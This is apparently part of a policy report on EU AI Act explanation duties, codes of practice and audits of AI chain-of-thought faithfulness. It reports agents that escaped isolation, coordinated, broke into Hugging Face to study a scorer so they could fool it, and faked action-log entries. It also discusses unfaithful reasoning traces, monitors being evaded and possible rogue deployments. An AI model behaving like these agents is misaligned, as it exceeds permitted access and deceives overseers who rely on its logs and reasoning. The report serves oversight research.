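| Credit scoring, recruitment, exam grading and most other Annex III uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
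| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise usually a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical software, lifts, toys and similar products, where product law already requires an outside assessment | A notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs assessment by a notified body under medical device law, so the dosing model would have an outside assessor. A bank could put its reasoning model into use without an outside assessor or any other outsider having read its traces. Cars and aircraft have their own approval laws, and Articles 13 and 14 do not apply to them directly.

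A notified body that can't verify conformity in any other reasonable way may request access to the trained model, including its parameters. With that access it could, in principle, run causal experiments on the model's activations, which customers can't do. But if the product runs on a model hosted by someone else, the product's provider has no parameters to hand over.

### The right to an explanation of a decision

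Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *Article 86* limits this right to uses listed in Annex III, which oddly leaves out some high-risk medical software. Emergency triage is on the list, so a patient whom a triage system has sent to the back of the queue could ask for an explanation. Dosing software is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on the list, so the parents of a child whose dose it set would have no such right under this article. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that the right also excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, including road traffic and the supply of water or electricity.

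It is unclear whether people can already use the right. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, in an edition that predates the amendment, gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. The postponed duties are mainly in Chapter III of the Act and this right is in Chapter IX, so the right may have taken effect on time. In that case, deployers would owe explanations more than a year before providers have to supply the information those explanations rely on.

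The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank can describe the role without using the model's reasoning trace, for example by writing that the model recommended a refusal and a loan officer agreed. The main elements are harder to explain unless the officer had reasons of her own that the bank can give. If she just followed the recommendation, the main elements are whatever led the model to make it, and a summary of an unfaithful trace would give the customer the wrong ones. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge a decision effectively, which a false explanation would not do.

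### "Actually applied": the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, provides a separate right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. That right applies to decisions made solely by automated means, while Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. An AlgoSoc opinion piece written before the Act's adoption argues that Article 86 can be useful even though the GDPR right exists. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

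On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the GDPR right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her this information, and the court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do.

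The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) requires the company to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. It might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise or intelligible explanation.

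The case did not involve a reasoning model, but the word "actually" creates a difficulty for anyone who uses one. Suppose a phone company has a reasoning model decide on applications, and it refuses a customer with the written reason that her payment history covers only eight months. The company copies this into its letter. An investigator then runs the application 100 times in each of three versions:

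| Application | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92 |
| Five years of payment history instead of eight months | 90 |
| A different postcode | 15 |

The postcode caused most of the refusals and the payment history had little or no effect, so the letter is false, although it is clear and concise. The customer might spend months building up a payment history and then be refused again. She would also never learn about the use of her postcode, which she might have good grounds to challenge as discriminatory.

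The company could argue that it passed on the model's reasons in good faith. This defence is weak because the Court's wording concerns the procedure applied, not what the company believed about it. No court seems to have ruled on this defence in a case about a chain of thought.

The Court's suggestion to vary the data is a better basis for the letter. It resembles the simulator test that removes the pedestrian and the van separately, and it works whether or not the model writes anything. The model's weights would record the procedure exactly, but no customer could understand them. Results like those in the table are understandable and true of the model, but they are incomplete. Varying one of several redundant facts may not reveal its influence, and the test can show the postcode's influence only if someone thinks to vary it.

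A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This could let an authority examine a raw trace that the customer can't see. With many hosted models, however, the company holds only an encrypted copy of the trace that it can't read.

### The Model Report for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including stricter ones for the most advanced. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. According to the Future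 of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. The report describes the model and its evaluations, justifies the decision to release it, and states the conditions under which that justification would fail. Signatories generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. If a deliberate change to a model triggers an update, they must finish the update before releasing the changed version.

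Unlike the Act's articles on high-risk systems, the Code deals with chains of thought directly:

- If a model's chain of thought has become less legible to humans, that is an example of what the Model Report should mention, because it affects how well safety measures work.
- After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's chains of thought, if available, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one.
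- Filtering out training data that could lead to "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces" is an example of a safety measure.
- Reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings" are an example of evidence that an evaluation is sound.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code and includes the appendix on evaluation teams. Both internal and external teams should get access to chains of thought, activations and other internal data "as appropriate", and enough time to do their work, which means at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

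The Code's treatment of the problem is well informed but consists mostly of examples. Signatories don't have to measure faithfulness, and the Code sets no minimum score. The "substantial decrease" that OpenAI found in Astra's monitorability seems to be the kind of change signatories are meant to report. Outsiders can't check what OpenAI told the AI Office, because companies publish at most a summary of the report.

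The Code is about systemic risks, and every signatory must assess four of them: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A Model Report would therefore also not settle whether a hospital can trust a model with doses.

### What five samples can show

For each relevant evaluation, the Model Report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The Code lists "trajectories", or records of a model's steps through a task, as one kind of sample, but it doesn't specify whether they must contain the raw chain of thought. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that when a model stops reasoning in text, only its inputs and outputs remain.

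If a behaviour occurs in a share q of runs, the chance that five random samples include at least one example is

1 − (1 − q)⁵

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance of at least one example in five |
|---|---|
| 0.063% (more serious misbehaviour flagged in Astra's simulated coding work) | 0.3% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 97% |

An assessor who finds no problem in five samples can conclude with 95% confidence only that the problem occurs in less than about 45% of runs. The assessor would need 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs.

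The samples are more useful for checking properties that most runs share. From five samples, an assessor can tell whether the task was realistic, whether the scoring program marked a correct answer as wrong, or whether a software fault made the model look less capable than it is. If the samples include raw traces, the assessor can also tell whether the reasoning is usually empty or unreadable.

Samples of a model's output reveal very little about faithfulness, even in large numbers. Each sample shows what the model wrote after reading one input, but not what it would have done with a different one. In the phone company example, 1,000 refusals that cite payment history would look consistent without revealing the effect of the postcode. The assessor would need pairs of runs whose inputs differ in one detail, and would have to repeat each pair several times because the answers vary by chance.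 The Code lets the AI Office ask for a larger random sample, but random samples would rarely contain such pairs.

### Harmonised standards and ISO/IEC TS 6254

The Act's broad wording leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities presume that systems following it meet the legal requirements it covers. The planned standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, matters most for written reasoning. The standards are late, which the law firm CMS gives as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

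In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 6254 on explainability. It describes what different groups, such as users, developers and policymakers, may want from an explanation, and which methods could provide it at each stage of a system's life. This could help a provider choose between options such as a summary for doctors and a set of data variations for auditors. Because the document is guidance, it can't be used to pass or fail an explanation.

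### The dosing model on the IEEE 7001 scale

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, grades the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 to 5. It has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system can therefore score 4 for users and 1 for accident investigators.

The dosing model that copies last month's dose could climb the whole scale for users:

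| Level | What users get | The dosing model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | It displays "180 mg" |
| 1 | A manual with general principles and examples | The manual gives the rule of 10 mg/kg |
| 2 | Interactive training material | Pharmacists practise on simulated patients |
| 3 | A brief explanation of the latest action, on request | "10 mg/kg × 18 kg = 180 mg" |
| 4 | An account of what the system would do in a given situation, on request | "If the child weighed 20 kg, I would propose 200 mg" |
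| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user | A running commentary, shorter in an emergency |

The explanation at Level 3 is false because the model never did the multiplication. IEEE 7001 defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of a decision, so the model violates the spirit of the standard. But the levels grade the kind of explanation a system offers, and an assessor could confirm that the button works without learning whether the text is true.

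Level 4 gives the assessor a prediction to test. The model has predicted that it would propose 200 mg for a child of 20 kg. If the assessor enters a record with that weight and last month's dose of 180 mg, the model proposes 180 mg, which contradicts its prediction. A few hundred such comparisons, on patients whose details have changed since their last visit, would show how far users can rely on the explanations.

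Neither IEEE 7001 nor ISO/IEC TS 6254 requires this comparison as a condition of passing. The harmonised standard on transparency would be a good place for it, because a provider could then gain the legal presumption only by showing that its system's explanations predict what the system does.

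## Independent audits and proposed reporting standards

Outside assessors can't check a developer's claims about its model's reasoning without seeing that reasoning. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers read raw traces from AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The researchers used the traces to work out why the agents had done it.

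### What the investigators had to work with

OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. In each one, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30–40% of the exercises are impossible to solve that way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

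METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the findings. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, and had two main sets of records:

- about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and often many millions of tokens long
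- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. A set chosen that way can't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts from a search for any contact with the agents' message board. The investigators then took 100 random messages and looked for the run that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because some transcripts had gaps, the investigators had records of a bit over 90% of the board's activity.

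### Why the agents attacked

METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marks the exercises, rather than by stealing answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not obtained its flag in the intended way. Learning how the scorer worked might have shown them how to fool it, which stolen answers would not have done. The agents' reasoning, their messages and the tasks they assigned one another all fit this account.

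The traces also show agents recognising that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their peers.

The agents may also have been influenced by things they did not write down, as with the professor's hint. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from one another. METR did not investigate this because training was outside the agreed scope.

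One way to test the conclusion about motive would be to tell new copies of the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If the conclusion is right, those copies should submit their flags and leave Hugging Face alone. METR could not run this test on the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

In at least 96 transcripts, an agent also faked an entry in its action log while testing ways to fool the scorer. The fakes METR found were small and obvious, but it can't rule out subtler ones. The agents showed no similar interest in altering their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. In one run, the agent noted in its reasoning that the fake had worked. Access to the reasoning therefore helped expose false log entries, a benefit that comparisons with action-only monitors usually miss.

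### How sure METR was

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

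Sol also ran about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR did not notice Sol lying in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have caught a lie. The conclusion about motive therefore depends heavily on one model's reading of other models' reasoning, with people checking selected passages. The broad account is still fairly reliable because three kinds of record support it, but the counts and individual stories are less so.

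METR calls its answers preliminary. A full investigation, including into whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The pilot risk report and embedded evaluators

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, conducted before the attack, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how each company used and monitored them.

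According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. METR first wrote a private report for each company. According to a copy of METR's announcement in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR published but had no editorial control.

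Embedded evaluators would go further by working inside a developer. Anthropic committed to the idea in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). The terms of access matter. At OpenAI, METR's investigators worked on the premises but had to ask for each dataset because they could not query the company's data directly.

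Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote an October update from Anthropic on what outside evaluators can expect. Anthropic said it would "generally seek" to share information about a model's architecture that is "highly relevant" to a risk assessment, but warned that such information could easily leak. In November, Davies and Bearman were still recommending that embedded evaluators audit monitorability, and they cited no completed audit.

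### Five indicators for every model

Most developers' figures on monitorability come from their own tests, which differ from one developer to the next. Davies and Bearman want all developers to report the same five kinds of information. Their list follows the conditions for useful monitoring: the model must need its chain of thought for complex reasoning, the text must be readable and faithful, a monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and the monitor must do better with the text than without it. Good results on the later conditions mean little if an earlier one fails.

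| Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Score out of 25 | Current disclosure by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw traces and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | 22 for traces, 17 for design | Partial for all three |
| Naturalness | Average legibility, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | 18 | Partial for all three |
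| Faithfulness | Results of hint, editing and paraphrase tests | 19, 19 and 20 | Partial for all three |
| Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | 19 | Partial for all three |
| Uplift | A monitor's results with and without the chain of thought | 16 | Full for all three |

The scores come from a comparison of 21 candidate measures. Each measure received 1 to 5 points on each of five criteria: how informative it is, whether a tested method exists, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily a developer can collect it, and how likely developers are to agree to it. Access to raw traces scored highest, with 22 of 25 points (5, 5, 5, 3 and 4). Davies and Bearman then chose the best candidate for each condition, with a few exceptions. They added architecture because a looped model, for example, can keep writing a chain of thought while relying on it less. They also combined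 three faithfulness tests because each detects a different failure.

Information that developers can easily report tends to get higher totals. "Optimization pressure", or training that rewards or penalises the content of the chain of thought, got the full 5 points for informativeness and is the best-documented cause of models hiding their intentions. But it scored only 7 on the other four criteria, because the information is sensitive and outsiders can't verify it, so it did not make the list. An auditor with deep access would still have good reason to ask about it.

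Some of the choices were also close. Detection scored 19 points, while reports of real incidents in which a model got past a monitor scored 18. The scoring guide defines only scores of 1 and 5. One author scored the candidates by judgement and a second reviewed the scores, though about ten outside experts commented on the leading candidates. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that the exact ranking is only indicative.

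### What three developers disclose

The comparison covers disclosures up to mid-October 2026. A "partial" rating typically means that a developer reported on only one method or subject area, published the result in a research paper rather than with the model, or gave a summary instead of the data. Anthropic and OpenAI publish faithfulness results from different tests, while Google DeepMind's safety reports include no regular faithfulness evaluation. Google DeepMind's legibility score for Gemini 4 Argon comes closest to the proposed measure of naturalness.

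Davies and Bearman argue that the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator. But developers have reported four of the five only in part. This suggests they can measure something under each heading, but it doesn't show that they would accept the full set.

Even the three companies rated "full" for uplift can't be ranked against each other. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare monitors that read actions, reasoning or both. Anthropic compares monitors with and without access to the reasoning on SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which a model tries to commit sabotage unnoticed. The tasks and measures differ, so a higher figure might only reflect an easier test.

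Uplift can also be negative. In the UK AI Security Institute's test on Astra's violations, it was −32 percentage points. An average over many tests could hide such a result. Davies and Bearman sensibly ask for results by scenario, including one in which the model's reasoning is a biased case for its actions.

### Licensing a claim about reasoning

A developer can report all five indicators and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Li and colleagues propose a short "licensing statement" for each claim about a chain of thought. The statement names the property claimed and the material examined. It also marks each link between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict as supported by a test, unsupported by a test, or assumed. "Unsupported" includes tests with inconclusive results.

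Two experiments led the researchers to treat the links separately. In the study of security flaws in code, they tested whether the written reasoning reflected DeepSeek-14B's computation. Probes could detect from the model's activations whether the reasoning contained steps such as identifying a vulnerability. But a simple program that used only the text did about as well, so the activations may just have reflected the text the model was reading.

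An intervention gave somewhat better evidence. When the researchers removed variation in the activations along a direction found by a probe, DeepSeek-14B's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and only 36 of the 59 pairs of outputs were clear enough to compare.

Even with the reference answer, the jury of models did worse than a rule that always answered "correct" (0.42 against 0.53). The researchers had deliberately included more cases that the monitor got wrong, so the 0.42 doesn't estimate performance in ordinary use. When they counted only whether the jury could separate correct analyses from all others, it scored 0.66 against 0.53, a difference that could be chance. Two people given the same material agreed with each other much more closely than the jury agreed with either, so an auditor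 shouldn't assume that unfaithful reasoning is to blame whenever a monitor fails.

The other study had the opposite result. Its monitor correctly identified whether an appeal to authority had swayed each of 22 answers, but the researchers could not find a compact part of the network responsible for the change. They made seven attempts, pasting in activations from runs without the appeal. A search found some promising places, but pasting there worked no better on the answers that had changed than on matched controls. The influence may be spread across the network, or the methods may have been too weak to find it. The monitor's success is therefore little evidence of how the influence worked.

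### A statement for a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses a reasoning model to suggest diagnoses from patients' records and referral letters. The hospital wants a monitor that flags suggestions swayed by a mistaken letter, and wants to show doctors the model's reasoning trace as an explanation. It plants a wrong diagnosis in the letters for 400 past cases. It then runs each case repeatedly with and without the planted diagnosis, and finds that the letter swayed the model in 100 of them.

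| Part of the statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Properties claimed | The trace is faithful, and the monitor can detect swayed suggestions |
| Material examined | Raw traces, patient records and suggested diagnoses; the monitor doesn't see the right diagnosis |
| From computation to trace | **Unsupported.** The trace mentions the letter's diagnosis in only 40 of the 100 swayed cases |
| From trace to suggested diagnosis | **Assumed.** The hospital could test this by changing a finding in the trace and checking whether the diagnosis changes as expected |
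| From trace and diagnosis to monitor's verdict | **Supported.** The monitor flags 80 of the 100 swayed cases and 15 of the other 300; without the trace, it flags 60 and 15 |
| Licensed | Sending flagged cases to a second doctor |
| Conditionally licensed | Telling doctors that the suggestion depends on the findings in the trace |
| Not licensed | Telling doctors that the trace shows what led to the suggestion |

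The monitor is right in 365 of 400 cases, or 91%, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 75%. This supports the claim that the monitor can detect swayed suggestions, but it misses 20 of the 100 in the test. The statement includes no limit on acceptable misses, so the hospital has to set one separately.

The rules can also discourage testing. A claim is conditionally licensed if one of its links is assumed and none is unsupported, but it is not licensed if a test of any link was inconclusive. A developer that never tests faithfulness can therefore get a better grade than one that tests it and gets an unclear result. Li and colleagues partly address this by requiring each assumption to come with a way of testing it. For a dangerous use, a regulator could refuse any claim with an untested link.

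An examiner also has to check what information the monitor had. In Li and colleagues' example, a university may use the monitor to flag swayed answers from a tutoring assistant "on cases like these". Their monitor had the answer key, so that permission would not extend to a student's new question, for which nobody has a key.

### Four levels of audit

Licensing statements organise the evidence, but they don't determine how much an auditor has to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers. They grade how much confidence others can place in the auditor's conclusions, unlike aviation's software levels, which grade the harm a failure could do.

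| Level | Time | Main access | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its programming interface, with chains of thought and the option to switch off safety filters; some internal documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; decision records; interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
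| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks on hardware; unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a Level 2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year and were not yet feasible in January. The paper recommends Level 1 as the minimum for all advanced AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

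Level 1 would give an auditor more than most customers get because it includes the chain of thought, which is enough for hint tests. Experiments on activations need access to the model's internals, which begins at Level 2. At Level 1, the auditor also has to accept the company's statements about training, including any assurance that it did not train the model on the content of its reasoning.

The paper's most useful warning is that an accurate audit of one system can still give a wrong picture of the company. In the Hugging Face attack six months later, for example, most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an audit limited to its public products would have missed that model.

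METR's investigation doesn't fit any one level. It included raw traces and staff interviews, but lasted only six days and had no access to the main model. It also used about $400,000 of computing credits, as much as some entire Level 1 audits might cost. An audit with long agent transcripts could therefore cost much more than estimated.

A hospital would still need its own tests. An audit might establish that a developer runs its safety tests as described, but it wouldn't show whether the developer's model copies old doses from the hospital's records.

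### Gaming and trade secrets

A developer can train a model to do well on a known test without improving the property the test is meant to measure. This can happen by accident. When NVIDIA's driving model was rewarded for good explanations, its explanations read better but matched the car's motion less often. Davies and Bearman therefore specify what developers should report but let developers choose the tests. They also expect that gaming one indicator would often make its results conflict with those of the other indicators.

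If a reporting standard doesn't specify the test, developers have no fixed target to train for, but they can choose a test that flatters their system. The choice can matter a lot, since changing only the classifier moved hint-test scores by almost 13 percentage points in Young's study. Brundage and colleagues offer a better solution, in which auditors choose the measures and run the tests where the company can't watch. For example, an auditor could keep its hints secret and replace them after each audit.

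Developers have reason to keep raw traces from the public, because competitors can use them to train their own models and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Both proposals would therefore give access only to qualified outsiders. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing from company mergers, where small "clean teams" read confidential records but take no part in decisions that could create a conflict of interest. They also describe secure computing systems that protect both the model and the auditor's tests, though researchers had so far tried one such system only on small models not in commercial use.

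Secrecy can prevent outside readers from checking an auditor's interpretations. METR quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in its private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the report. Readers can't compare the paraphrases with the original passages, so they have to trust METR's interpretation.

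### Whether the auditor is independent

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and computing credits. It also needs their cooperation for future evaluations. METR admits that it worried a harsh Hugging Face report might discourage developers from allowing future investigations, and that this influenced some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by the report's conclusions. The team was not obviously deferential, since Greenblatt has also been a prominent critic of Astra's design.

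OpenAI's control over the terms is a bigger problem. The company set the dates under investigation, agreed which questions were in scope and could redact any non-public information. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, with a law compelling companies to cooperate if necessary. Under such a law, investigators wouldn't need a company's invitation.

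Brundage and colleagues propose milder safeguards for ordinary audits. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. From Level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay them. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about what it was withholding. Several members of the group work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. The safeguards are still sensible, and most have precedents in financial auditing.

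### When disclosure changes no decision

OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, and released Astra anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability. They still think disclosure helps, because researchers and governments can respond to a decline they know about, and a developer may be more willing to make sacrifices for monitorability if it knows that its competitors are doing the same.

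The benefits of reporting depend on someone acting on the reported figures. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. They also want governments to require audits when they buy AI for uses such as health care.

A hospital could put the same idea into its contract by requiring the supplier to repeat the test before every model update. The monitor in the invented example missed 20 of 100 swayed suggestions, so the contract could require the supplier to keep the old version if the monitor missed more than 25 with the new one. The supplier would then know the consequence of a bad result before running the test.
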